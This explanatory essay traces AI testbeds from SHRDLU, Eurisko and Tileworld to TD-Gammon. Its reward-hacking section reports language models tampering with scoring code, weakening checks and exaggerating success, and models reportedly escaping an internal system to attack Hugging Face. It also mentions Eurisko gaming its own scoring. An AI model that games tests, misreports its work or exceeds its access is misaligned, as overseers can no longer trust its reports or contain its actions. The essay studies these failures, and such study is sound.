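The University of St Andrews lecture slide *The problem with SHRDLU* gives another reason. The program mixed language processing with planning, which made it hard to draw general lessons from it. Winograd had mixed them deliberately, arguing that nobody could understand language by studying grammar, meaning and reasoning separately, because people use all three at once. SHRDLU could work out what the sentence about the blue pyramid meant only because it could check the scene while parsing. Anyone reusing this method would need an equally complete description of their scene.

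Ben-Avi compares SHRDLU's parts to a committee of specialists with no one in charge. Ben-Avi argues that their output stayed relevant because their tasks were so narrow, but that a program with more varied knowledge would need something to direct its parts. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by giving SHRDLU that knowledge.

Some parts of SHRDLU did work outside the blocks world. Once the dictionary contained a few facts about the words, the grammar could parse a question about how many eggs someone would have used in a cake if they hadn't learned that their mother's recipe was wrong. SHRDLU could not answer the question, because it had no knowledge of cakes. This suggests that the main problem was missing knowledge rather than entanglement, which should have made the grammar fail too. Ben-Avi also describes PLANNER as a primitive version of Prolog, so some of the method lasted longer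 than the program.

### Winograd's later view

Winograd came to share some of Dreyfus's doubts. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, he "lost faith" in AI and began teaching the philosopher Martin Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford. He stressed how hard it was to formalise the common-sense background that determines which goals and strategies are relevant.

In a 1991 interview, Winograd said he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line, and that there was only "some probability" SHRDLU would answer a question that wasn't in it. He had been under pressure to produce a good demonstration rather than a program other people could use. Minsky and Papert had already warned readers that the conversation worked because the user stayed within the program's limits. A test on held-out sentences would have shown how narrow those limits were. SHRDLU may have generalised poorly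 even within the blocks world.

*SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, a forum post, suggests that experts were optimistic anyway because they knew how simple the program was, so its fluent answers seemed to show that understanding was simple too.

### Blocks with disguised names

The blocks world remained a standard problem for planning programs, and in 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues used it to test language models. Their benchmark, PlanBench, gives a model a written description of some blocks, four possible actions and the conditions for each action. The model writes a plan, and a program checks whether it works. As in SHRDLU's world, the list of objects and actions is complete.

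The main set of problems uses three to five blocks. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways when the hand is empty. The hand can also hold any one of the five while the other four are in one of 73 arrangements, which adds 365 states for a total of 866. A conventional planning program can search so few states almost instantly.

A language model might succeed by drawing on the many texts about stacking blocks in its training data, so PlanBench includes a "Mystery" version with disguised names. Picking up a block is called "attack", and a block that is on another is said to "crave" it. The rules are the same, so swapping the names turns a correct plan for one version into a correct plan for the other. If a model does worse on the Mystery version, the wording must be the cause. The words could also mislead a model that plans well, so the researchers made another version that uses random strings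 of characters as names.

The disguise would not have affected SHRDLU's planner. A programmer could rename "support" throughout its rules and data, and the arm would make exactly the same moves. Early language models, unlike SHRDLU, could talk about kites and birthdays, but they planned badly once the names changed. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati report that GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary problems and Llama 3.1 405B about 63%, but that none of the models of this kind reached 5% on the Mystery version.

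OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that worked through a problem at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. It solved 37.3% when random strings replaced the misleading words, so those words cannot have been the only difficulty. It also solved only about 24% of larger problems with ordinary names, which used 6 to 20 blocks.

Newer models narrowed the gap. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested three of them on harder problems from a planning competition. With ordinary names, GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA, an established planning program. All three still did worse when the names were disguised, but the drop was smaller than for earlier models.

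## Eurisko and other programs that won through loopholes

Winograd had to write SHRDLU's knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wanted a program that could discover things its programmer had not told it. For his doctorate he wrote AM, short for Automated Mathematician, which started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function. AM altered and combined its concepts until it reached numbers, arithmetic and primes. But *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that after about 200 discoveries AM began defining useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

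Lenat suspected the heuristics he had written for sets did not suit numbers. In AM's successor, Eurisko, he stored heuristics in the same format as every other concept, so the program could alter and test them too. He then tried the program on several subjects, including a war game.

### Designing a fleet

In the Trillion Credit Squadron version of the game Traveller, each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat writes in his 1983 article *EURISKO* that a ship has about 50 parameters, such as armour and fuel, with roughly ten possible values each. That makes about 10^50 possible designs per ship, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships. The designs decided most battles, so Eurisko did not need to be good at tactics.

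Lenat typed in 146 concepts that described the rules, the weapons and the battles. Each concept had a worth score from 0 to 1,000. The energy gun started at 500, but simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to it. Ships with energy guns kept losing, and the gun's worth fell to 100.

Eurisko learned design rules by comparing fleets. After a simulated battle, it listed the differences between the winner and the loser and proposed several rules, any of which would have favoured the winner. For example, the winner might have had both more armour and smaller ships. Eurisko first checked the rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The surviving rules then guided the next changes to the fleet. If fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A,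 Eurisko kept all the rules involved but lowered their worth, and then tried a very different design.

Lenat had started Eurisko with a fleet of about twenty large ships, each carrying one huge gun. The game's designers had calculated that this kind of fleet was the best possible, and most players brought one to the 1981 tournament. After about 10,000 battles and 1,300 hours of computing, Eurisko had arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost about 15 ships and destroyed five. That was 16% of its own fleet but 25% of the opponent's, and after four exchanges it had 46 ships left against one. Eurisko won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

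### What the fleet exploited

Some of Eurisko's advantages came from oddities in the rulebook. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the largest power of ten below its current size, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Most of its ships also carried a single laser, which was useless in combat but absorbed damage that would otherwise have hit something important.

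The program discovered another trick by accident. In one simulated battle, the only survivor of a bad fleet was a lifeboat so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it. The rules allowed a player to leave one ship in the front line while the others withdrew for repairs. A fleet with an unhittable boat could therefore restart any battle it was losing. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the 1981 final, the opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

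Lenat described these discoveries as "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights", and believed that little of it would apply to real ships. He also thought Eurisko's lack of common sense had helped it. Human players borrowed ideas that work in real life, which led them to the kind of fleet the game's designers had expected.

Lenat contributed a lot to the victory. Each morning he read the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, adding that neither could have won alone. The split is his estimate, since he reports no run in which the program designed a fleet without his help.

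### New rules in 1982

The organisers changed the rules before the next tournament. In a draft of possible changes, *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) complained that some games had lasted more than 400 turns without a result. The new rules banned repairs in battle, which made the unhittable boat almost worthless. Lenat told Johnson that the final version came out only a week or so before the tournament, too late for Eurisko to start again from scratch.

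Most of the old designs were now illegal or useless, but many of the general heuristics still worked. One was to choose values close to the limit but not at it, as with the 96 ships out of a possible 100. In 1982 this heuristic led to a ship with practically no defences, which filled a key role in the new fleet. Most of the other ships were fast and had no armour, the opposite of the year before. Eurisko won again, and the organisers told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

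The fleet stopped working when the rules changed, but some of the knowledge behind it still applied. That knowledge only had to carry over to a new version of the same game. Lenat's own wording limits the heuristic to Traveller fleets, and he still removed Eurisko's bad ideas each morning.

Eurisko also exploited a loophole in its own scoring. One of its first new heuristics reached a worth of 999, and Lenat could not see why until he found that the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth. The heuristics could rewrite almost any part of Eurisko, including any safeguard he might add, so he put a small part of the program where they could not change it.

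### Why AM and Eurisko worked

Lenat also tried Eurisko on other subjects. In chip design it found a simple device that computed two logical functions at once, and while studying its own programming language, Lisp, it exposed a small bug. In elementary mathematics it found no powerful new heuristics. The method could be used outside games, but it worked much better in some fields than in others.

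Lenat and Brown's 1984 paper *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* attributed much of the programs' apparent success to representation, the form in which a program stores its concepts. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp. Its test for a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in both places produced a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Many basic mathematical ideas are short in Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another.

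Making small changes to programs stopped working as AM's definitions grew to half a page, because a small change to a long program usually breaks it. Heuristics were even harder to change successfully, since many had parts longer than a page. Over several years Lenat divided them into dozens of labelled parts, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. Eurisko's changes then began to produce useful heuristics again.

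If Lenat and Brown are right, success in one field is weak evidence of success in the next, because someone must first find a representation that suits the new field. Eurisko did some of this work by defining new kinds of labels, but Lenat did much of it. Haase, who rebuilt parts of AM and Eurisko, agreed in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that the representation had to fit the field. He added that AM could not always build on its own results. The step that took AM from lists to numbers worked only once, because that step could not handle the kind of concept it had produced. Lenat himself recognised that concept and named it "Numbers".

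Other researchers were less satisfied. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, counted three explanations that nobody had tested rigorously. Lenat and his co-authors had credited AM's success to its heuristics, then to its representation, and had later blamed its limits on a lack of general knowledge about the world.

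Dietterich guessed that AM's ways of combining concepts led to so many interesting ones that even a brute-force search would have found them. A student at Carnegie Mellon had already written a program that rediscovered many of AM's concepts, from addition to square roots, by brute force and without editing their definitions. This is evidence against the idea that Lisp was essential to AM. But Dietterich's explanation, like Lenat and Brown's, depends on a fortunate match between the subject and the program's operations, so it gives no more reason than theirs to expect success in a new field.

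### A boat that would not finish the race

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The boat went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well under the rules as written while missing what the designers wanted. It differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward may be correct but the agent learns a different goal.

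Invented numbers show why circling can score more points than finishing the race. Suppose a game lasts at most 180 seconds. Racing to the finish takes 90 seconds, earns 300 points from targets along the way and 100 for finishing, and ends the game. Elsewhere on the course, three targets worth ten points each reappear every six seconds, just as the boat completes a circle.

- racing: 300 + 100 = 400 points
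- circling: (180 / 6) × 30 = 900 points

Once the boat has stumbled on the circle, training will favour it.

The designers might raise the bonus for finishing to 700 points. Racing would then earn 1,000 points, more than circling for the whole game. But if the targets are close to the start, the boat can earn even more by circling for 90 seconds and then racing, for a total of 450 + 300 + 700 = 1,450 points. It will finish the race, but only after wasting half the game. A better solution is to count each target only once. Circling then earns 30 points in total, so the boat should race even with the original bonus.

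The program steering the boat had no information about what the designers wanted, and Eurisko had the rules of Traveller but no information about what a sensible navy looks like. One might therefore have expected specification gaming to fade once AI systems understood people's intentions.

### Language models that cheat on tests

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that tampered with scoring code or found the expected answer instead of working it out. This is specification gaming, though researchers who work on language models usually call it reward hacking. In METR's tests, an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of roughly 30%. The difference may be because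 the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, but the tasks may also have been harder.

METR found these cases by checking unusually high scores and by asking another model to look for cheating, then reviewed the suspicious runs by hand. When it compared the two methods on runs from an older model, each missed cases the other had found, so the true rates may have been higher.

Unlike the boat, o3 could often identify its own cheating. After it produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. On one task it planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original instructions, in 16 when told not to cheat, and in 14 when told that the work would help Alzheimer's research. With so few runs, a difference of two could easily be chance. METR knew of only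 one person who had cheated in a similar way, although people had a financial incentive to score well. But people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returned to toy environments to study the problem. It tested leading models on text versions of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. The models earned high rewards but failed on several of the hidden scores. Further reinforcement learning on smaller models did not help, because they settled on a rewarding strategy before finding the safe one. The CoastRunners boat could get stuck in the same way. The study did not test whether its findings transfer to coding agents.

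Other experiments used tasks closer to real programming. For *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of reward hacking, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Half the runs included an instruction to avoid strategies that would generalise poorly, but the instruction did not reliably reduce reward hacking.

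Models can search for shortcuts even when none exist. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models unseen problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak answers. That would make it a form of overfitting, although searching for an answer is also a sensible thing to try when stuck. In 2025, METR had similarly seen o3 often write code to read answers that nobody had supplied.

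Frequent cheating makes scores hard to interpret. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and was trying to estimate the length at which the model would succeed half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Faulty graders add to the problem in many agent benchmarks.

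It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites two studies in which they generally did, each with one model family as an exception, and a third in which they cheated less. He finds clearer evidence that models' methods of cheating have become more sophisticated.

### Beyond the test

Reward hacking in training can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Rogero describes a study Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat in coding environments became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

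The researchers got better results by explicitly telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. A model that then exploits a loophole is still following instructions, so training does not reward it for disobeying them. Nobody fully understands why this helps, and later work has found that the protection is incomplete. METR suggests using detected cheating to fix the scoring function instead of punishing the model, since punishment may teach it to cheat less visibly.

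Fixing known loopholes may not stop a program from finding new ones, as the Traveller organisers discovered. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026. In July OpenAI removed the models' administrator access and fixed the flaws they had used, but continued training them. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

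The attack was real, but the models were still trying to pass a test. The research organisation Transluce examined records of people using coding agents for ordinary work. According to Rogero, it found many cases in which agents exaggerated their success or weakened checks on their work, with severe examples in nearly 2% of the sessions. The lesson of CoastRunners therefore seems to apply outside games and tests. The rates from *BAITBENCH* are harder to apply to ordinary work, because it offered its agents a shortcut on purpose, while a customer's software project may not contain one.

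## Tileworld and the dispute over simulated testbeds

*BAITBENCH* gave up some realism for control by planting shortcuts on purpose. Planning researchers argued about the same trade-off around 1990, mostly over a simulated world called Tileworld. They wanted to know how an agent should divide its time between thinking and acting when the world changes while it thinks. They could not study this in the blocks world, where nothing moved unless the arm moved it.

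### A grid with a clock

Tileworld, which Pollack and Ringuette introduced in 1990, is a grid containing an agent, tiles, obstacles and holes. The agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes until the holes are full. Objects appear and disappear during a run, so a hole may vanish while the agent is heading for it, or a more valuable one may open nearby. The clock keeps running while the agent decides what to do.

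The adjustable settings include how quickly and predictably the world changes, how much the holes differ in value and difficulty, and how fast the agent thinks relative to how fast it moves. *Collected Notes from The Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop* (Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1991), a record of a 1990 meeting at NASA, reproduces Martha Pollack's slides on Tileworld. She compared the grid to office hallways, with the agent as a delivery robot, tiles as things to deliver, and new holes as delivery requests. But she kept the world abstract so that people interested in scheduling or logistics could use it too.

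### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to measure when an agent should stick to its plan. Their bold agent carried out a whole plan before reconsidering, while their cautious agent reconsidered at every step. They varied how fast the world changed and how long the agent took to make a plan. Faster worlds offer more holes, so raw scores from different worlds are hard to compare. Kinny and Georgeff therefore used a ratio:

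effectiveness = points earned / points available from all the holes that appeared

An agent that earns 80 points in a run with 200 available has an effectiveness of 0.4.

All the agents became less effective as the world changed faster. In slow worlds the bold agent did better, because the cautious one spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. In fast worlds where planning was quick, the cautious agent did better, because it soon gave up on holes that had vanished and took advantage of new ones. Slower planning shifted the advantage back towards the bold agent. A compromise agent, which kept to its plan but made a new one if its target vanished, did better than one that kept to its old plan.

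A simple example shows how the two factors interact. Suppose a hole is ten moves away and each move takes one unit of time. The bold agent plans once, and the cautious agent plans before every move. The hole either stays open or vanishes just after the third move. If it vanishes, the bold agent still makes all ten moves, while the cautious agent turns to another hole the next time it plans. The table gives the time each agent spends on the hole.

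| Time to make a plan | Hole stays: bold | Hole stays: cautious | Hole vanishes: bold | Hole vanishes: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 15 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 50 | 14 | 15 |

Both agents fill the hole if it stays and fail if it vanishes, so the faster one does better. When planning takes 0.5 units of time, the cautious agent loses 4.5 units on each hole that stays and saves 6 on each that vanishes. It therefore saves time overall if more than 4.5 / (4.5 + 6), or about 43%, of holes vanish. When planning takes 2 units, the threshold rises to 86%. At 4 units, the cautious agent is slower whether the hole stays or vanishes.

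Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* describes a larger experiment on the same question. The original Tileworld gave agents little to think about, because every goal was to fill a hole and every way of filling it earned the same points. In the new version, tiles had shapes, and matching a tile to its hole earned more points. The agent could carry several tiles at once, but this burned fuel faster, so it sometimes had to visit a petrol station. Pollack's team tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running each of the 154 combinations 51 times.

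The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, but the difference was not enormous, and at the slowest and fastest rates it could have been due to chance. As the world sped up, the advantage grew and then shrank. Pollack's explanation is that in a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has plenty of time to consider them. In a faster world, ignoring new options saves more valuable time, but the agent also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly everything.

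Cautious agents never outperformed committed ones in these experiments, unlike in Kinny and Georgeff's. One reason may be that Pollack's strategy lets even a committed agent consider a new option if it looks important enough. The committed agent could then have had some of the benefits of caution without constant reconsideration.

### The 1993 exchange

Steve Hanks, a planning researcher at the University of Washington, doubted that researchers could learn much about harder problems from such results. Hanks, Pollack and Paul Cohen set out their disagreement in a 1993 article, *Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures* (AI Magazine, Vol. 14 No. 4).

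Hanks began by pointing out, in a passage that *Ecological Validity* quotes, that Tileworld agents had at most four basic actions and never had to reason about indirect effects. They also had complete, perfect information without using any resources to get it, and their goals all had the same form and hardly affected one another. Their planning method was practical only because of these simplifications, so he did not count the agents themselves as significant progress. Lessons from Tileworld might still help someone design a more interesting agent, but no number of further runs in the same Tileworld could show that those lessons held without the simplifications.

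Pollack and Cohen started from a different problem, that results are hard to explain in a complicated world. If a delivery robot is late less often with a new planner, the reason may be the planner, or it may be that the hallways were emptier that week. In Tileworld, an experimenter can change the planner, keep everything else the same, and repeat the test thousands of times. Pollack writes that her team gave up realism, "in the short run, at least", to get enough control for systematic experiments.

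They also wanted experiments to do more than rank programs. In a paper for the 1990 workshop, Cohen and Adele Howe complained that AI researchers mostly gave demonstrations. People who aim for a benchmark tend to treat any unexpected behaviour as a bug and remove it, though it might have suggested a new hypothesis. Cohen and Howe proposed testing hypotheses about why a system behaves as it does in a particular environment. In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) made a similar case about algorithms in general, arguing that competitions show which one is faster but not why.

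Pollack's explanation of her Tileworld results can apply in places where the scores themselves mean nothing, such as a hospital. She attributed the results to the time an agent spends reasoning and the opportunities it misses, and a hospital robot faces both problems. She expected to find a similar rise and fall in the value of commitment elsewhere, with the peak in a different place depending on which problem mattered more.

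Hanks could accept all of this about Tileworld and still doubt that a cause isolated in a small world would act the same way in a larger one. Pollack and Cohen considered this a reasonable hypothesis to test next, though they, like Hanks, did not think that a good Tileworld player would make a good robot. Hanks thought the experimenter should give an argument for the hypothesis, because what a testbed leaves out may interact with what it measures.

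For example, agents in Tileworld get information without having to go and find it, whereas a robot in a real building may have to travel to learn whether a request still stands. That makes caution take more time, which favours the bold agent. But the robot's information also goes out of date without its knowledge, so a bold agent may spend longer on useless errands. Tileworld does not show which effect is larger.

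An experimenter could add a charge for information and run the tests again, much as Pollack's team added fuel and shapes. Commitment was still beneficial after those additions, which is some evidence for her side, though limited because the agent was still on a grid with few kinds of goals. Hanks could also name another simplification each time she removed one. No series of experiments could remove them all, so both sides eventually have to judge which of the remaining ones matter.

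Jaime Carbonell, Tom Mitchell and Allen Newell had suggested a more direct way to find out how widely a design applies. In their proposal to the 1990 workshop, a system and its human developer receive a new task from a familiar field. The developer may reprogram the system in any way, and the clock runs from when they learn what the task is until the system performs it by itself. The system is judged by the range of tasks it can take on in an acceptable time. A planner that depended on Tileworld's simplifications would do badly, because its developer would have to rewrite most of it.

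### A more realistic simulator

One possible compromise was to simulate something closer to a real job. *Trial by Fire* (Cohen, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) describes Phoenix, a simulator of forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. It used real map data, and its fires spread faster uphill, downwind and through brush. A simulated fire chief sent out bulldozers to clear strips of land that the fire could not easily cross. Each bulldozer had only the information it had observed or received from others. It had to react within seconds to stay on a road while following a plan that covered several hours.

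Phoenix was still a controlled environment. Researchers could script a fire that threatened houses instead of forest once the wind rose and changed direction, and then replay it with a different planner. By 1990 its developers had run more than 2,000 fire-fighting episodes.

The extra detail made the results harder to interpret. Tileworld had a single score, but Phoenix recorded the forest and houses burned, the agents lost, the fuel used and the time taken. A planner could improve one of these while worsening another. In workshop slides, Pollack criticised Phoenix as complex, closely tied to fire-fighting and lacking well-defined measures. *Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents* later added that Phoenix had no general way to measure how complex or changeable its environments were, and that Tileworld had the same weakness to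 some extent. Without such a measure, it is hard to tell whether a factory or hospital resembles the worlds in which a planner did well.

### Brooks and the real world

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to simulation itself. In his slides for the 1990 workshop, he called simulations "doomed to succeed", a phrase he credited to David Miller, who had taken it from Takeo Kanade. A simulator contains only the difficulties its programmers included, and they can easily leave out the ones their agent cannot handle.

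Brooks also called simulations "sensation starved" and thought they usually led researchers to work on the wrong problems. A Tileworld agent receives the exact position of every hole, whereas a delivery robot has to work out from noisy sensors where it is and whether the door ahead is open, which may be the hardest part of its job. Brooks added that it was difficult to move a system from a simulator to a world rich in sensations. Researchers later reduced this problem with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's properties during training.

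He therefore wanted to test robots in the real world, on tasks such as fetching an object, building a map or staying hidden. He also wanted a cheap standard robot so that laboratories could compare results. But he acknowledged that such tests would be hard to standardise. Nobody can give two robots the same sequence of inputs, and differences too small for the sensors to measure reliably can change what a robot does. A result may also depend more on the sensors and motors than on the program.

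Pat Langley of NASA thought these difficulties were a reason to use artificial worlds. He thought real problems have practical importance but do little to help separate the causes of good and bad performance. In *Intelligence without Robots*, published in the same issue of AI Magazine as the 1993 exchange, Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks by proposing to test agents in real software, such as operating systems and databases. These are working environments that nobody built as a test. An agent can act in them without a body, so its developers need not spend years on hardware such as cameras and wheels, but it must still plan with incomplete information.

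Etzioni's proposal answers the charge that an agent without a body must live in an invented world, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a planner will work on a robot. Agents can also fail in simulation, as they did in Pollack's fastest worlds, so "doomed to succeed" is an exaggeration. Brooks's point about perception is harder to dismiss, because it challenges the same assumption that Hanks questioned. If deciding what to do depends heavily on what an agent can perceive, an experiment that provides perfect perception may reveal little about how the agent would decide or perceive.

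David Chapman, who had written programs that played video games, thought that a simplified world could be too hard. Programmers often imitate an unpredictable world by adding random events, but events in real places usually follow patterns. For example, people in an office may send most of their parcels before lunch, and a robot could learn to wait near the mail room then. If requests arrive at random, the robot has no pattern to learn. Chapman's own programs relied on helpful features of their games, such as important objects that were usually easy to spot. He concluded that no single world could be an accurate benchmark, and that researchers needed a set of worlds that differed in both their helpful features and their difficulties.

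### What an experimenter must supply

Real-world tests do not remove the need to generalise, because a robot that works in one laboratory's hallways may fail in a hospital. Whether the experiment was simulated or real, the experimenter needs to explain what caused the result and have evidence that the conditions the explanation depends on hold in the new setting.

An agent deciding whether to stay committed to a plan faces a trade-off, because reconsidering takes time but can prevent wasted journeys and missed opportunities. Applying this reasoning to a hospital robot would require measuring how long the robot takes to plan and to move, and how often staff cancel their requests. Suppose it can make a new plan in a hundredth of a second and needs a minute to cross a ward. If it receives cancellations by radio, reconsidering takes almost no time, so the reasoning that supported commitment in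 Pollack's Tileworld would here support reconsidering often. If the robot has to drive back to the nurses' desk to learn of a cancellation, checking takes much longer, and it should probably finish most of its deliveries first.

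## Self-play in backgammon and Go

While planning researchers were arguing about Tileworld, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained the backgammon program TD-Gammon by self-play. It learned from games against itself, as Samuel's checkers program had, and came close to matching the best players in the world.

### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces in opposite directions along a track. A player who lands on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start, and several pieces together can block the opponent's way. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains why the deep search that worked in chess did not work for backgammon. Each turn has 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each roll, which gives about 420 possibilities for one turn and about 176,000 for two. A backgammon program therefore has to judge positions well without looking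 far ahead.

TD-Gammon used a neural network to evaluate positions. In the simplest version, the inputs recorded only how many pieces each player had at each location. These inputs fed a layer of hidden units, each of which computed a weighted sum and mapped it to a value between 0 and 1. The hidden units fed four outputs, which estimated the chances that White or Black would win normally or win a gammon, which counts double. The program played both sides, scoring the position after every legal move and picking the best one for the player whose turn it was.

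The weights started out random, so the first games were random too and could last for thousands of moves. Only the end of a game gave the network a definite result to learn from. The temporal-difference method, which gave the program its name, also let it learn along the way, by moving each estimate towards the next one. For a single output, the rule is

change in weights = α × (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) × sum over k from 1 to t of λ^(t−k) × gradient of Y[k]

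Here Y[t] is the estimate at turn t, and α is a small number that controls the speed of learning. The gradient measures how much an estimate would change if a weight rose slightly. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly a correction affects earlier estimates. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y[t+1].

Suppose the estimated chance of winning rises from 0.50 in the second position of a game to 0.60 in the third, with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7. For one weight, the gradient is 0.2 in the first position and 0.5 in the second.

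- sum: 0.7 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.64
- change in the weight: 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.50) × 0.64 = 0.0064

This change alone raises the estimate for the second position by about 0.5 × 0.0064 = 0.0032. The other weights get their own corrections at the same time.

The final result also kept the network from learning scores that were consistent with each other but meaningless. A network that gave every position the same score, for example, would be wrong at the end of every game. Samuel had prevented this problem by fixing the value of piece advantage by hand.

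The network learned simple tactics, such as hitting enemy pieces and not leaving its own exposed, within a few thousand games. The best version without built-in backgammon knowledge had 40 hidden units and trained on 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won a computer tournament in 1989. Tesauro then created TD-Gammon 1.0 by adding Neurogammon's hand-made features, such as the strength of a blockade, to the inputs. The versions that played the champions therefore used human knowledge of the game.

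| Version | Games against top players | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Version 2.0 had trained for longer and looked two plies ahead. *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon*, a short online history, reports that version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games. The opponents varied and luck matters a lot in 40 games of backgammon, so the scores alone are weak evidence of steady improvement. But Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played the last 40 games, judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans.

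TD-Gammon changed how people played backgammon. For 30 years, experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a bold move that left a piece exposed. The program rated a different move higher, and that move did better when the program played out both positions thousands of times with random dice. A few top players tried the new move and won tournaments, and the old one almost disappeared.

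The program managed this even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point, more than the usual difference between a good move and a slightly worse one. Tesauro argues that because the positions it compares differ by only one move, the network makes nearly the same error on each and can still rank them correctly. These errors would not cancel when a player decides whether to double the stakes, because that decision depends on the estimate itself. This may be one reason Robertie still found small mistakes in the program's doubling.

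### Method or game?

Tesauro thought the dice had helped. They pushed the program into varied positions and helped to end even randomly played games. He warned that in a game without dice, a program might explore a narrow range of positions and develop "some horrible strategy" that worked only against itself.

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University (Martha Pollack, who introduced Tileworld, is a different researcher) suspected that backgammon deserved more of the credit than the temporal-difference method. To test this, Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, replaced the method with hill-climbing, one of the crudest available. They set all 3,980 weights of a similar network to zero, made it the champion, and then repeated three steps:

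1. Copy the champion and make small random changes to the copy's weights.
2. Have the two play pairs of games, with the same dice but the order of play reversed.
3. If the copy wins at least three games out of four, move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's.

Pollack and Blair later raised the requirement to five games out of six, and then seven out of eight. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on experts' preferences. Their best networks won about 45%. They considered these networks roughly equal to Tesauro's early ones, though Tesauro partly disagreed in a commentary in the same issue of the journal.

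Pollack and Blair then looked for what made backgammon so easy to learn. Using positions from the champion's own games, they estimated each side's chance of winning, which usually stayed between 15% and 85% while the two sides' pieces could still hit each other. A player who blunders early can still win, so a network can still learn from the later moves. They did not think randomness was enough, because Monopoly also has dice, but an early lead there tends to grow. They also found that networks learned more slowly from a fixed opponent than from the current champion, which was always about as good as the networks themselves.

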